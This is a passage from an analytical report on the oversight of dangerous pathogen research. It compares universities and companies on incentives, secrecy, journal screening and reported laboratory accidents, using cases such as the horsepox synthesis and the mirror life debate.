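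The two outside members are supposed to correct for this, and GAO found some evidence that they help. About 70% of the chairs said that outsiders voiced community concerns, suggested worthwhile improvements and made the review of colleagues' proposals more impartial. Three-quarters would have kept the outsiders even if NIH had not required them. Chairs at companies (63%) were more likely than those in the public sector (42%) to say that outsiders raised scientific issues the committee would have missed.

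However, most of these outsiders came from genetic engineering themselves. Only about a quarter of committees had an outside member with a background in public health, which the chairs considered the most useful background. Two outsiders can also be outvoted on a committee of five. Adelman doubted that community participation worked "anywhere" as NIH had intended.

Boston gives outsiders more power. An independent committee convened by the city's health commission must approve all research in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and the city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest projects. As of 2022, the council had never used that power. Kate Mellouk, who ran research compliance at Boston University, said the local rules slowed research and did not necessarily make anyone safer. Leon Bethune of the commission replied that its inspections gave residents an assurance "that federal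 oversight alone cannot provide." Neither offered accident figures, but the arrangement keeps the local knowledge and adds reviewers who gain nothing from the project.

### NIH's 2026 draft

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The current guidelines apply only when scientists alter DNA or RNA, so a harmless modified bacterium may need more review than a deadly natural virus. The new policy would cover all laboratory biohazards that may threaten human health, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions. Unlike the current guidelines, it would not cover genetically modified plants. To keep the workload down, a committee could let one or a few of its members approve lower-risk projects.

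Like the current guidelines, the policy would apply to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money, including a company with a single grant, and would be voluntary for everyone else.

Institutions would have to keep minutes and incident reports on a public website for at least five years. They would have to notify NIH within about 24 hours of a suspected laboratory infection, a release that could endanger the community, or any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, and send a full report within 30 days. They would also have to post reports of minor incidents that NIH never sees. If these rules had applied in 2013, the public would probably have learned of the Wisconsin accidents within months.

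People may report less if every report goes online under their institution's name. NIH's draft partly addresses this by proposing a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, which would collect and analyze incident data with the names removed. Institutions could report near misses to it in confidence, and NIH promises not to punish them for what they report unless somebody was infected or the agent escaped into the environment. Campus safety staff had suggested anonymous reporting when their professional association met with NIH, according to NIH's notes from the meeting (*CSHEMA Summary*, 2026). The center could provide the national figures that the United States lacks, but it would collect little data on companies that take no NIH money.

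NIH has not adopted the critics' most ambitious ideas. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter control of pathogen research, wanted a policy that covered everyone and had the force of law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), but the draft policy is still a condition of funding. It would bar committee members from voting on projects in which they have a personal stake, but the institution's own employees could still form the majority. NIH would have to approve each institution's written assurance of compliance, for up to four years at a time, but it does not include routine inspections among its listed duties.

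Biosafety staff worry more about resources. ABSA International (2026), their main professional body, supported stronger and more professional committees but warned NIH against duplicating existing rules. Participants in the campus safety meeting expected smaller institutions to struggle with a wider scope, and some wanted a share of grant money set aside for biosafety. NIH has acknowledged that institutions will need resources and has promised guidance materials. A committee that reviews more research with the same staff may read each protocol less carefully.

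Comments on the draft policy closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH does not seem to have published a final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current guidelines will stay in force until at least June 2027.

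## What do researchers and companies gain or lose by taking risks?

A biosafety committee reviews an experiment only after a scientist has decided to propose it, and its members are rarely present when someone carries it out. What happens before and after the review depends heavily on what the people doing the work stand to gain or lose.

### How scientists get ahead

Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. A scientist who arrives second may get little credit for years of work, so scientists have an incentive to finish quickly and publish in full. In the earlier formula, haste raises $A$, the chance of an accident, and full publication raises $P$, the chance that a stranger uses the results to do harm. Surprising results also earn more credit than dull ones, which probably raises $N$, the number of dangerous projects.

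Publications help professors win the grants they depend on. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a report on academic chemistry, says that professors at most American research institutions must raise much of the money for their equipment, supplies and students from outside sponsors. Universities often put funding and publications first when they decide on promotion, salary and laboratory space. The report found that their job advertisements can be quite specific about publications but rarely mention safety. A professor who spends a month improving safety gets little for it, while a rival may have spent the month on another paper, and this also raises $A$.

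Professors also run their laboratories with little supervision. The Council compared them to small business owners, and university leaders to mayors, who can send inspectors but don't tell each owner how to run the shop. Department chairs usually serve for three to five years, then return to being colleagues of the people they would have had to discipline. This independence can raise or lower $A$, because it lets a careful professor run an excellent laboratory but also lets a careless one continue for years. Laboratories therefore vary widely, and the worst ones matter most when the research is very dangerous.

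Students and junior staff do much of the hands-on work. They are often inexperienced, and many leave soon after learning the job. One student told the Council that "time is thesis," meaning faster results bring an earlier degree. Students also depend on the professor for both their pay and their degree, which makes it harder to report a hazard or a near miss. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) cites a 2010 survey in which 52% of graduate students and 71% of faculty said they at least occasionally worked alone in the laboratory, a practice that industry forbids. High turnover may also raise $T$, the chance of theft or misuse, because more people gain access to the materials over time.

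### The death of Sheri Sangji

On 29 December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring a highly flammable chemical when it spilled and set fire to her clothes. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns less than three weeks later.

*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) describes most of the pressures above in its account of Sangji's accident. Patrick Harran, who ran the laboratory, knew that Sangji had little experience working independently but said he had not trained her to handle this kind of chemical. A more senior researcher who may have given her general advice did not think he had ever read the manufacturer's safety instructions. University policy did not formally require protective equipment. Safety officers knew that laboratories used it inconsistently,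 but they had no power to punish anyone. In the previous 14 months, UCLA had also failed to report two similar, nonfatal accidents to the state regulator.

Prosecutors brought what Galasso and colleagues call the first criminal case against a university professor over laboratory safety. The case ended in an agreement, without a conviction. UCLA inspected laboratories more often, improved training and gave lab coats and goggles to thousands of researchers, according to *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015).

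Many professors expected stricter rules to slow their research. Galasso and colleagues tested this with the publication records of 592 chemistry laboratories across the University of California from 2004 to 2017. They compared laboratories that did experiments with those that did only theory or computing, because the new rules hardly affected the second group. After 2008, the experimental laboratories published about 3% less per year than the comparison group would predict, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The few laboratories that had used dangerous chemicals most heavily cut back on flammable compounds and on hazardous ones they didn't know well, but their overall research agenda didn't change.

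The study measured publications and choice of chemicals, so it can't show how many accidents the rules prevented. But it suggests that a university can make its scientists more cautious with little loss of output. It is unclear whether universities will do so before somebody dies. More than ten years after the accident, Ménard and Trant knew of no laboratory head who had lost a job or a grant over a poor safety record.

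### Are academic laboratories 11 times more dangerous?

In 2013, three senior executives at Dow, Dow Corning and DuPont wrote to *Chemical & Engineering News* that researchers were 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. They cited federal statistics and called the facts "unequivocal." The journalist Jyllian Kemsley asked them where the number came from. She said they had compared the injury rate for whole academic institutions with the rate for all of Dow, as the blogger Chemjobber (2013) reported in *A very good point by Jyllian Kemsley*.

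The figures therefore included groundskeepers, dining halls and factories, and may have left out injured students. Chemjobber (2016) reports in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* that the magazine eventually called the statistic inaccurate in a note attached to the letter.

An older version of the claim, that academic laboratories have 10 to 50 times as many accidents, has even less evidence behind it. Safety specialists traced it to a colleague, James Kaufman, who told a UCLA chemist that it was his own estimate from many years before (Schroeder (2016), in *Source of the OSHA statement*). In the same email discussion, Robin Izzo, Princeton's head of environmental health and safety, wrote that several universities had compared their injury rates with those of companies known for safety and found no significant difference. Her comparison has much the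 same weakness as the executives', since most injuries at a university happen in maintenance, cleaning and catering.

There is better evidence that academic scientists take fewer precautions. Ménard and Trant report on a survey in which researchers in three sectors answered the same questions.

| Researchers who said they... | Academia | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| assessed risks before experiments | 18% | 36% | 43% |
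| consistently wore lab coats | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

People tend to exaggerate their good behavior in surveys, and industrial researchers may exaggerate more if their employers insist on the rules. Even so, academia comes last in every row, and the gaps are wide. Scientists' sense of safety is a poor guide to how safe they are. In another survey, of about 2,400 scientists, 86% thought their laboratories were safe, yet nearly half had been injured (Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*).

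Fewer precautions do not necessarily lead to more serious accidents. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that academic experiments cause fewer serious accidents than industrial work partly because they are usually small and intermittent. It adds that a university that never has a bad accident gets little prompting to review its habits. Nobody has the data to settle the matter. The US Chemical Safety Board had recorded 120 academic laboratory accidents since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths, but it heard only about severe ones. In several studies, between a quarter and over a third of laboratory staff had been in an accident that their supervisor never heard about.

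Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to pathogen research. Rules on chemicals are looser than those on biological agents, and a chemical fire mostly hurts people in the building, who have their own reasons to avoid it. But if scientists neglect safety when they could be hurt themselves, it is hard to be confident that they will take more care when the danger falls mainly on strangers.

### What companies stand to gain and lose

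Companies also have reason to hurry, because the first to reach the market may win a patent or most of the customers. This competition, now intense among AI companies, raises $A$ much as the race to publish does. A company's hierarchy lets managers stop unsafe work, but it also lets them speed it up. The National Research Council quoted an analysis of a well blowout in which management had failed to check whether measures to save time and money added to the risk.

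Companies don't reliably profit from caution either. Galasso and colleagues reviewed research on companies and found mixed results. One study found that organizations with safer workplaces were less likely to survive, and several linked performance pay and a faster pace of work to more accidents. Another found that stricter government inspections had no significant effect on productivity. Little of this research was about laboratories, so it mainly casts doubt on the idea that the market drives careless firms out of business.

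Liability should reduce $A$, and also $T$ if a court would blame the company for poor security. It works best for harm that is frequent and easy to trace, such as staff injuries. It works less well for pandemics, because they are rare, investigators might never establish where one began, and a company can't lose more than it owns. Insurance has similar limits. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more. But it has almost no claims history from which to price the risk of an escaped pandemic virus, so it will probably cap the cover or exclude the risk, leaving the company with little or no cover for the most harmful kind of accident.

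Drug and vaccine regulation gives companies strong reasons to keep good records and test their products carefully, because a rejected application can waste years of spending. But the regulator mainly judges whether the product is safe for patients, and an early experiment with a dangerous virus may be over long before anyone applies for approval. This pressure therefore does less for $A$ than it first seems to.

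Companies do have a clear incentive to guard information. A result that a competitor can read is worth less, which lowers $P$. A firm that protects its commercial secrets will probably also secure its freezers.

### Is there anything to sell?

Some people think companies will mostly avoid work on enhanced pathogens because nobody would buy one. This is largely right for experiments like the H5N1 studies, because anyone can use their findings for free once they are public. Even a modest fine or an insurer's objection would be enough to deter a company that expects no profit.

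The argument fails when the experiment is a step toward a product that does sell, as with Tonix's horsepox project, which was meant to lead to a vaccine. Drug developers need to know whether a virus can become resistant to their drug, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy. They also need animals that fall ill with the disease they are trying to treat, as did the MERS researchers whose work fell under the 2014 pause. Many such experiments would be much less dangerous than the H5N1 work, but companies still have a commercial motive to do them.

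Contract research is another exception, because the company is paid to run experiments for clients and doesn't need a product to sell. The client could be a drug company, or a government that wants to know how bad a threat might become. This arrangement can weaken both parties' sense of responsibility, because the laboratory is doing what the client ordered and the client never handles the virus.

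Having nothing to sell should therefore make companies less likely to pursue the most speculative projects, but it has little bearing on the rest. By the same reasoning, a company would be hard to stop once an enhanced pathogen promised a profit. Professors can be just as reluctant to give up a line of research, but some scientists have recently done so.

### Scientists who argued against their own goal

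Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, as gloves do. Mirror life, which no one has made, would be built from the opposite versions. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favorite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a nonprofit laboratory, recalled in an interview for *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that "everybody" thought the idea was cool. The foundation paid several groups to do early work, and public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

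By 2024, many of those at the meeting had changed their minds and feared that mirror bacteria could evade the defenses of people, animals and plants and spread largely unchecked. That December, 38 scientists described the danger in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They proposed banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and proposed that funders refuse to pay for it. Glass signed, as did Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the original grant. Two of the 38 later wrote for Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology.

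The scientists' warning about mirror life is the best recent example of academic restraint. They spoke up before anyone had been hurt, though no law required it, and at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed in creating it. Academic freedom helped, since a professor can publicly abandon a research goal without asking investors. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass says he could imagine a drug company doing the opposite and promising to build mirror life "that is completely safe."

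Restraint also required fairly little sacrifice. The scientists were giving up a distant hope, not a finished result like Fouchier's, and their proposal left most research on individual mirror-image molecules unrestricted. Ordinary academic review had not flagged the danger either. Glass remembered no immunologist or infectious disease specialist at the 2019 meeting, and the work was funded anyway. The concern came from work by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whom Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker, had begun funding that year to study biological threats. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, the microbiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and Relman could not find a colleague able to dismiss them. Academics did most of the thinking, but they needed a funder that was looking for dangers to get them started.

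Other scientists think the warning goes too far. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He objects to a broad moratorium on early research that might lead to medicines. He made his case in a September 2025 comment in *Nature*, listed by *Mirror Life* (2025), shortly before meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies about where to set limits. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin put mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. Esvelt replied that nobody had seriously weakened the argument that mirror life could be catastrophic, and that the work should stop, perhaps permanently.

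Few people in this dispute want to build a mirror organism. They disagree about which earlier steps come too close to building one, and restricting those steps would hinder work that laboratories are doing now. Zhu has research to protect, but that doesn't make him wrong. Adamala and Glass were arguing against their own past interests, which is good evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right about the biology.

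The warning has had some effect. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropic funders say they will not pay for research leading to them. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks. But Ireland (2026) noted in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that prevention is proving harder than people might expect. A funder's refusal would not stop a company with its own money, and scientists who have pledged not to pursue a project can't commit others to do the same.

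### Sector or organization?

Some of these incentives follow the sector closely, while others vary so much within it that the label "university" or "company" says little.

| Incentive | University | Company | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | Earns credit | Helps competitors | Sector |
| Choosing projects | Must interest other scientists | Must promise a return | Sector |
| Junior staff | Many are trainees who soon leave | More are long-term employees | Sector |
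| Stopping unsafe work | Hard for anyone above the laboratory head | Easy for managers who want to | Sector, then managers |
| Time pressure | Rivals and grant deadlines | Rivals and dwindling cash | Organization |
| Liability and reputation | More to lose at a rich, famous university | More to lose at a large, established firm | Organization |
| Reporting accidents | Varies with the laboratory head | Varies with the managers | Organization |

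How much an organization has to lose matters a good deal in dangerous research. A large drug company with dozens of products could lose them all through one bad experiment. A start-up with one product and six months of cash may go bankrupt if it slows down, so an accident adds little to what it already stands to lose, and it has more reason to take the risk. Universities also face legal pressure. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the biologists at Asilomar in 1975 began drawing up guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability and laboratory leaks.

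After Sangji's death, UCLA had the same tenure system and the same need for grants, but a laboratory head could now face prosecution and inspectors came more often. If incentives can change that much within one university, a funder deciding where to place a dangerous project would learn more by asking who can stop the work, and what happens to a junior researcher who reports a mistake, than by asking whether the laboratory makes a profit.

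## Does open publication make dangerous research safer or riskier?

Professors earn credit by publishing their findings, while companies often benefit more from keeping theirs secret. In a 2003 joint statement on security, 32 journal editors reaffirmed that scientific papers should contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. According to the National Academies, they also accepted that some information is too dangerous to publish, though they could not define it in advance. The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reported that the group wanted papers to keep the detail needed for verification and omit anything dangerous to the public. These aims conflict when the method needed to verify the work is itself dangerous.

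A company can choose what to reveal about an invention. A patent requires the company to describe the invention publicly, but lets it stop others from using it for a limited time. A trade secret is protected only as long as it stays secret. Many biotechnology companies patent a product and keep much of the know-how behind it secret. The US government can block a patent application if disclosing the invention might harm national security. According to the National Academies, such applications are the only private research the government can classify, apart from nuclear weapons information.

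### Knowing that and knowing how

Open publication can reduce risk. Other laboratories find mistakes when they try to repeat a result, and critics can debate a hazard only if they know about it. People working on defenses also learn which threats they need to counter. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese researchers quickly shared the virus's genome, and *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes such sharing as a cornerstone of the scientific advances that followed.

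The main argument against openness is that nobody can take a publication back. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who raised the alarm about mirror life, warned that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to release dangerous knowledge permanently (ScienceAlert). A journal can still publish a delayed paper later, which favors delay when the possible harm is very large, though delay also does harm if defenders need the information now.

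Much depends on what exactly becomes public.

| What becomes public | Use to people preventing harm | Use to someone planning harm |
|---|---|---|
| That a project exists | They can question it before it starts | May show where to find the materials |
| That it succeeded | They can prepare for the danger | Shows that an attempt could work |
| How the scientists did it | They can check the result and build on it | Saves time and mistakes |
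| What went wrong | Other laboratories can avoid the same accident | Usually little |

A government deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine often needs to know only that something is possible, not how to do it. NSABB's first advice on the H5N1 papers relied on this distinction. Publishing a method is easier to justify when it is already well known, or when defenders need it and can act on it faster than an attacker could. Publishing is most dangerous when the method is the main thing an attacker lacks and no defense exists.

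In 2013, researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic details because nobody knew of an antidote. According to the National Academies, later work showed that existing antitoxins could block the strain's toxin. The precaution proved unnecessary, but the researchers couldn't have known that at the time, and they could still release the data later.

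Dangerous details can never be fully separated from the rest of a study. Esvelt thought the horsepox study was dangerous partly because of its methods and partly because news coverage showed that such work was possible. A group that would have given up after a few failures may persist if it knows that others have succeeded.

### Horsepox: a university, a company and a journal

The recreation of horsepox at the University of Alberta, which became public in 2017, combined academic and industry practices. Noyce and Evans acknowledged that Tonix paid for the project and that the laboratory had also received long-term support from Canadian public funders. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Esvelt wrote that nobody disputed that making the virus was physically harmless, but people argued about what others could learn from it.

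Making the virus may not have been necessary. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reported that David Evans, who led the work, had learned in 2014 that CDC held a natural sample. He told NPR that CDC would have supplied it for research, but he worried that a forgotten restriction could stop Tonix from selling a vaccine made from it. The published paper called the sample "unavailable for investigation." Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, said he learned of the sample only in February 2017, from a scientific article, and would not have wanted to synthesize the virus if he had known. Evans said the confusion was "probably my fault," though he thought the two had discussed the sample.

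Inglesby argued that more openness at the design stage might have led CDC to share its sample. If so, secrecy about the plan made the project riskier by hiding a safer alternative.

The project did pass several reviews. The university's biosafety officers approved it, and, as described earlier, the authors sought legal advice and federal opinions on their paper. But Evans himself told WHO that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of some of the steps. Canada's dual-use oversight applied regardless of who funded the work but left the institution to review the risk, according to ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*. Gregory Koblentz thought this oversight should have caught the project.

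Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees research with the remaining smallpox virus. Its members learned about the horsepox virus in November 2016, when he gave an unscheduled presentation on work he had already finished. He pointed out that he had told another WHO group in 2015 about his contract talks with a company interested in making a pox virus. WHO ended his membership of the committee in 2017, after he declared his relationship with Tonix.

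A couple of journals then turned the paper down, and at least one noted that it would raise biosecurity concerns. *PLOS One* sent it to a special committee of about half a dozen people, who discussed it by email for a couple of weeks and consulted no outside security experts. The committee's chair, the poxvirus specialist Grant McFadden, said he knew Evans well, as nearly everyone in the field does. The committee agreed unanimously that the study used known methods, gave no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus," and might improve vaccines. The journal published it in January 2018.

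Koblentz attacked each part of that reasoning in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). He argued that the scientists had overcome real technical obstacles and that others could apply their solutions to smallpox. He also thought the vaccine had poor prospects, since the United States already stockpiled a safer one and had no interest in developing another. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told NPR that the paper described things he would not have known how to do. David Relman had asked the journal why it could not withhold some details while people discussed them. Ron Atlas, a member of the journal's committee, saw the letters of protest only a few days before publication, though he didn't think they would have changed his mind.

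Evans replied that his team had described nothing that "isn't well-known in the field" (CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*). Noyce and Evans added that talented scientists could work from existing papers without a blueprint. They said the work still required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They argued that governments should control dangerous pathogens, as Canada does by criminalizing possession of smallpox virus, rather than try to hold back techniques that could also lead to cancer treatments.

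The paper is less useful to an amateur, who lacks the scarce skills needed, than to a trained team new to this kind of virus, which could save time by reading how somebody else solved the problems. Evans told WHO that the project was "a stark demonstration" that someone could recreate smallpox, but he defended publishing the paper by saying that it contained nothing new. Both can be true if the techniques were old and only the proof was new, but then announcing the result alone would have delivered most of the warning. Inglesby wouldn't accept even the warning as a reason for such an experiment, because scientists could justify creating almost any new danger by saying that they had shown it exists.

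Both the company and the university had reasons to publish. Lederman said that without a paper Tonix had "no way" to communicate with investors and partners, and that a patent application would reveal everything anyway. An approved smallpox vaccine could also earn the company a transferable voucher for faster drug review, which might sell for hundreds of millions of dollars. A small company whose main asset is its research may be no less likely to disclose it than a professor.

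### How journals screen papers

The American Society for Microbiology has one of the more thorough systems for screening papers. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) described how the society's 16 journals automatically search manuscripts for worrying terms, including the names of select agents, while reviewers answer a set of questions about possible misuse. An editor-in-chief examines any paper flagged by either check and can pass it to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. The society had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with editorials.

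David Resnik and colleagues wrote to 400 life-science journals some years ago, and 155 replied. Of those, only 7.7% had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. Some large publishers now have such policies. Springer's, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, allows editors to order a separate review of the risk of misuse and requires them to decline a paper when that risk outweighs the benefits.

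Journals seem to rarely refuse dangerous papers outright, but nobody collects figures across journals. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors have almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety precautions. Quiet changes may be more common, since *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several occasions on which editors persuaded authors to remove or alter details. Refusals may be rare because few papers are dangerous, or because editors miss the dangerous ones or don't want to reject them. Editors also have no official body to consult. NSABB reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, but the government then removed the review of specific experiments from its charter. Arturo Casadevall, a former NSABB member and journal editor, wants a national board that could advise editors.

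The U.S. government asks little of journals in its July 2026 policy. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits their funder placed on information, and the status of their institution's review only if the journal tells them to include such details in the cover letter. Journals "should consider" creating a review procedure, and editors "could consider" examining potentially dangerous work more strictly. The policy also lists early notice to publishers as a safeguard that a funded project's risk plan may include. Such notice could give an editor months to find a suitable reviewer, but the editor isn't required to find one.

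Authors can also avoid journals by posting preprints, papers made public before journal review. Many biologists post theirs on the server bioRxiv. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for worrying terms and found them in 2,361. An AI model scored the 1,000 most recent of these for dual-use content and flagged 232. If it flagged the rest at the same rate, the total would be about 1% of all the preprints.

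This figure roughly indicates how much material a screener might want to examine, not how much is dangerous. The researchers didn't read the full papers or have experts check the scores on a large scale. A second AI model gave the same 1,000 preprints an average score about one-sixth as high, so the share flagged depends heavily on which model scores them. Even so, a strict journal can do little about a method that has been on a public server for months. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports that publishers and editors who met in September 2025 raised the same weakness.

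### Why submission is too late

By the time a paper reaches an editor, the experiment is over and any new virus already exists, so refusing to publish can't lower the chance of an accident or theft. The authors have probably discussed the results with colleagues and presented them at meetings, as the National Academies committee under Gerald Fink warned in 2004. They have also spent years on work that their careers depend on, which makes refusal harder for everyone.

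A single refusal doesn't keep a paper out of print either. Suppose that each journal has a chance $q$ of refusing a dangerous paper, that the journals decide independently, and that the authors try up to $n$ of them. The chance that one accepts it is

$$1 - q^n$$

If five journals each have an 80% chance of rejecting a paper and decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will accept it. Real editors share many of the same standards, so the true figure would be lower, but the most permissive journal still determines whether the paper is published. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* calls this kind of problem, in which many people decide separately and only one has to go ahead, the "unilateralist's curse".

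Editors could reduce the problem by warning each other, but they have no settled way to do so. Casadevall reported in *Journal Review Policies WG Update* that no journal had a policy for a worrying paper it rejected for ordinary scientific reasons. The authors could send it to another journal. At a meeting described by *Science Editor*, editors asked whether they should alert other journals, and many opposed even contacting an author's institution unless they suspected misconduct.

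Journal review is still worthwhile because it can lower $P$, the risk from publication, and because some dangers become clear only once researchers have the results.

### What corporate secrecy hides

A company that keeps its methods secret also lowers $P$, without needing an editor's help. This protection is imperfect because employees change jobs and thieves can steal files. Secrecy may also raise $N$, the number of dangerous projects, if several companies repeat a hazardous experiment without knowing that another has already done it.

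The greater drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't question a project they have never heard of. If Tonix had made horsepox in its own laboratory and kept quiet, the methods would have been safer from misuse, but nobody outside would have asked whether the virus was needed. Hiding accidents is harder to defend than hiding methods, because accident reports could help other laboratories learn from the mistakes and would be of little use to an attacker.

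Government oversight doesn't necessarily make this information public. Freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Under the July 2026 policy, agencies will treat institutions' reports of privately funded dangerous work as proprietary business information where appropriate. So an official may know about a company's project when the people living near it don't. That is better than nobody knowing, but the public has to trust the official to act.

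Academic openness does not always extend to decisions about risk. *PLOS One* published the horsepox methods in full, but neither the journal nor the university published its deliberations about the risk. Inglesby wanted both to release them, and Resnik has since called for more transparency in journals' dual-use reviews.

It would be safer for institutions to reverse this by publishing their risk reviews and accidents and restricting the few truly dangerous methods. Companies could do much of that without losing a commercial advantage, since a count of needle injuries would help a competitor little. But a company that published its accidents voluntarily would look more dangerous than rivals that stayed silent, so few are likely to start unless the law requires all of them to.

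## Where do pathogens escape or go missing more often?

Canada comes closest to having the figures to answer this question. Its licensed companies report about a ninth as many accidental exposures per licence as its universities. Safer work may explain some of that gap, but a licence can cover a small firm or much of a campus, and some accidents go unreported.

In most other countries, the evidence comes from lists that researchers have pieced together from journals, news stories and official records. These lists are useful for learning how accidents happen but much less useful for comparing universities with companies.

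### What the lists leave out

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 accidental leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Those proportions overstate how deadly leaks are, because a leak that harms nobody outside the laboratory is unlikely to be reported in print.

A review by Blacksell and colleagues found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of these incidents involved staff making mistakes with procedures. *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* (Bang, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate search that covered only 2011 to 2020 yet found 338 laboratory infections, nearly half of them from *Salmonella*.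 Such totals depend heavily on where researchers look and what they count. In about two-thirds of the 338 cases, Bang and colleagues could not tell what type of laboratory was involved.

Reviewers who classify laboratories usually do so by function. In one review of infections from 1979 to 2004, described by Garbuglia and colleagues, clinical laboratories had 471 bacterial infections and research laboratories had 84. Research laboratories had more viral infections, with 418 compared with 181 in clinical laboratories. These counts don't separate academia from industry, because a research laboratory can belong to either a university or a company.

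*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) does name institutions. It catalogues 71 accidental and deliberate events involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The search was not systematic, and the table contains errors, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium. Manheim and Lewis think the true number of events is much higher. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71.

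At least eleven American universities appear in the catalogue for 2002 to 2006. That count on its own doesn't show that academia is worse than industry, because some of the information came from freedom-of-information requests by the Sunshine Project, the watchdog that had asked biosafety committees for their minutes. A company with no public money had no such records to hand over.

### American select agent reports

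The Federal Select Agent Program has better information because institutions in every sector must report to it. Its 2024 annual report describes the 230 registered institutions in some detail.

| Type of institution | Share of the 230 | Number with BSL-3 laboratories | Approvals for staff to handle select agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 36% | 69 | 3,517 |
| State or local government | 29% | 65 | 972 |
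| Commercial | 17% | 16 | 1,221 |
| Federal government | 13% | 20 | 2,763 |
| Private nonprofit | 5% | 11 | 752 |

Five of the eight institutions with BSL-4 laboratories belonged to the federal government, two were academic and none was commercial. So companies may have fewer serious accidents with the deadliest agents simply because they rarely handle them.

In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, a term that includes workers' exposure to an agent as well as its escape from containment equipment. None of the releases caused illness. Of the reports, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that found a dangerous bacterium in a patient's sample, and 83 came from registered institutions. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives an earlier count of 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, of which 11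 involved infections. Nobody died, and none of the infected workers passed the disease on.

The program breaks down institutions, containment levels and staff approvals by sector, but not accidents. It must know where each report came from, so it could presumably publish that breakdown easily. Until it does, nobody outside government can tell whether the academic 36% account for more or less than their share of the 83.

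The program also states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since it began in 2003. Manheim and Lewis mention that Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago scientist, died of plague in 2009. His death doesn't contradict the program's statement, because he was working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted. But a comparison of deaths by sector would give a different answer depending on whether it included him.

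### Canada's figures by sector

Canada's licensing law covers far more pathogens, and laboratories must report accidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the 928 events reported between 2016 and 2022. The agency ruled out 101 of them. The rest were 361 exposures, 355 incidents without an exposure and 111 other notices, such as planned changes to a laboratory's containment.

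The exposures affected 781 people, 96% of whom did not develop an infection. Laboratories rated 84% of the exposures as negligible or minor, although they were assessing their own incidents. The rate peaked at 9.4 exposures per 100 licences in 2018 and fell to 3.7 in 2022, perhaps partly because the pandemic disrupted ordinary work.

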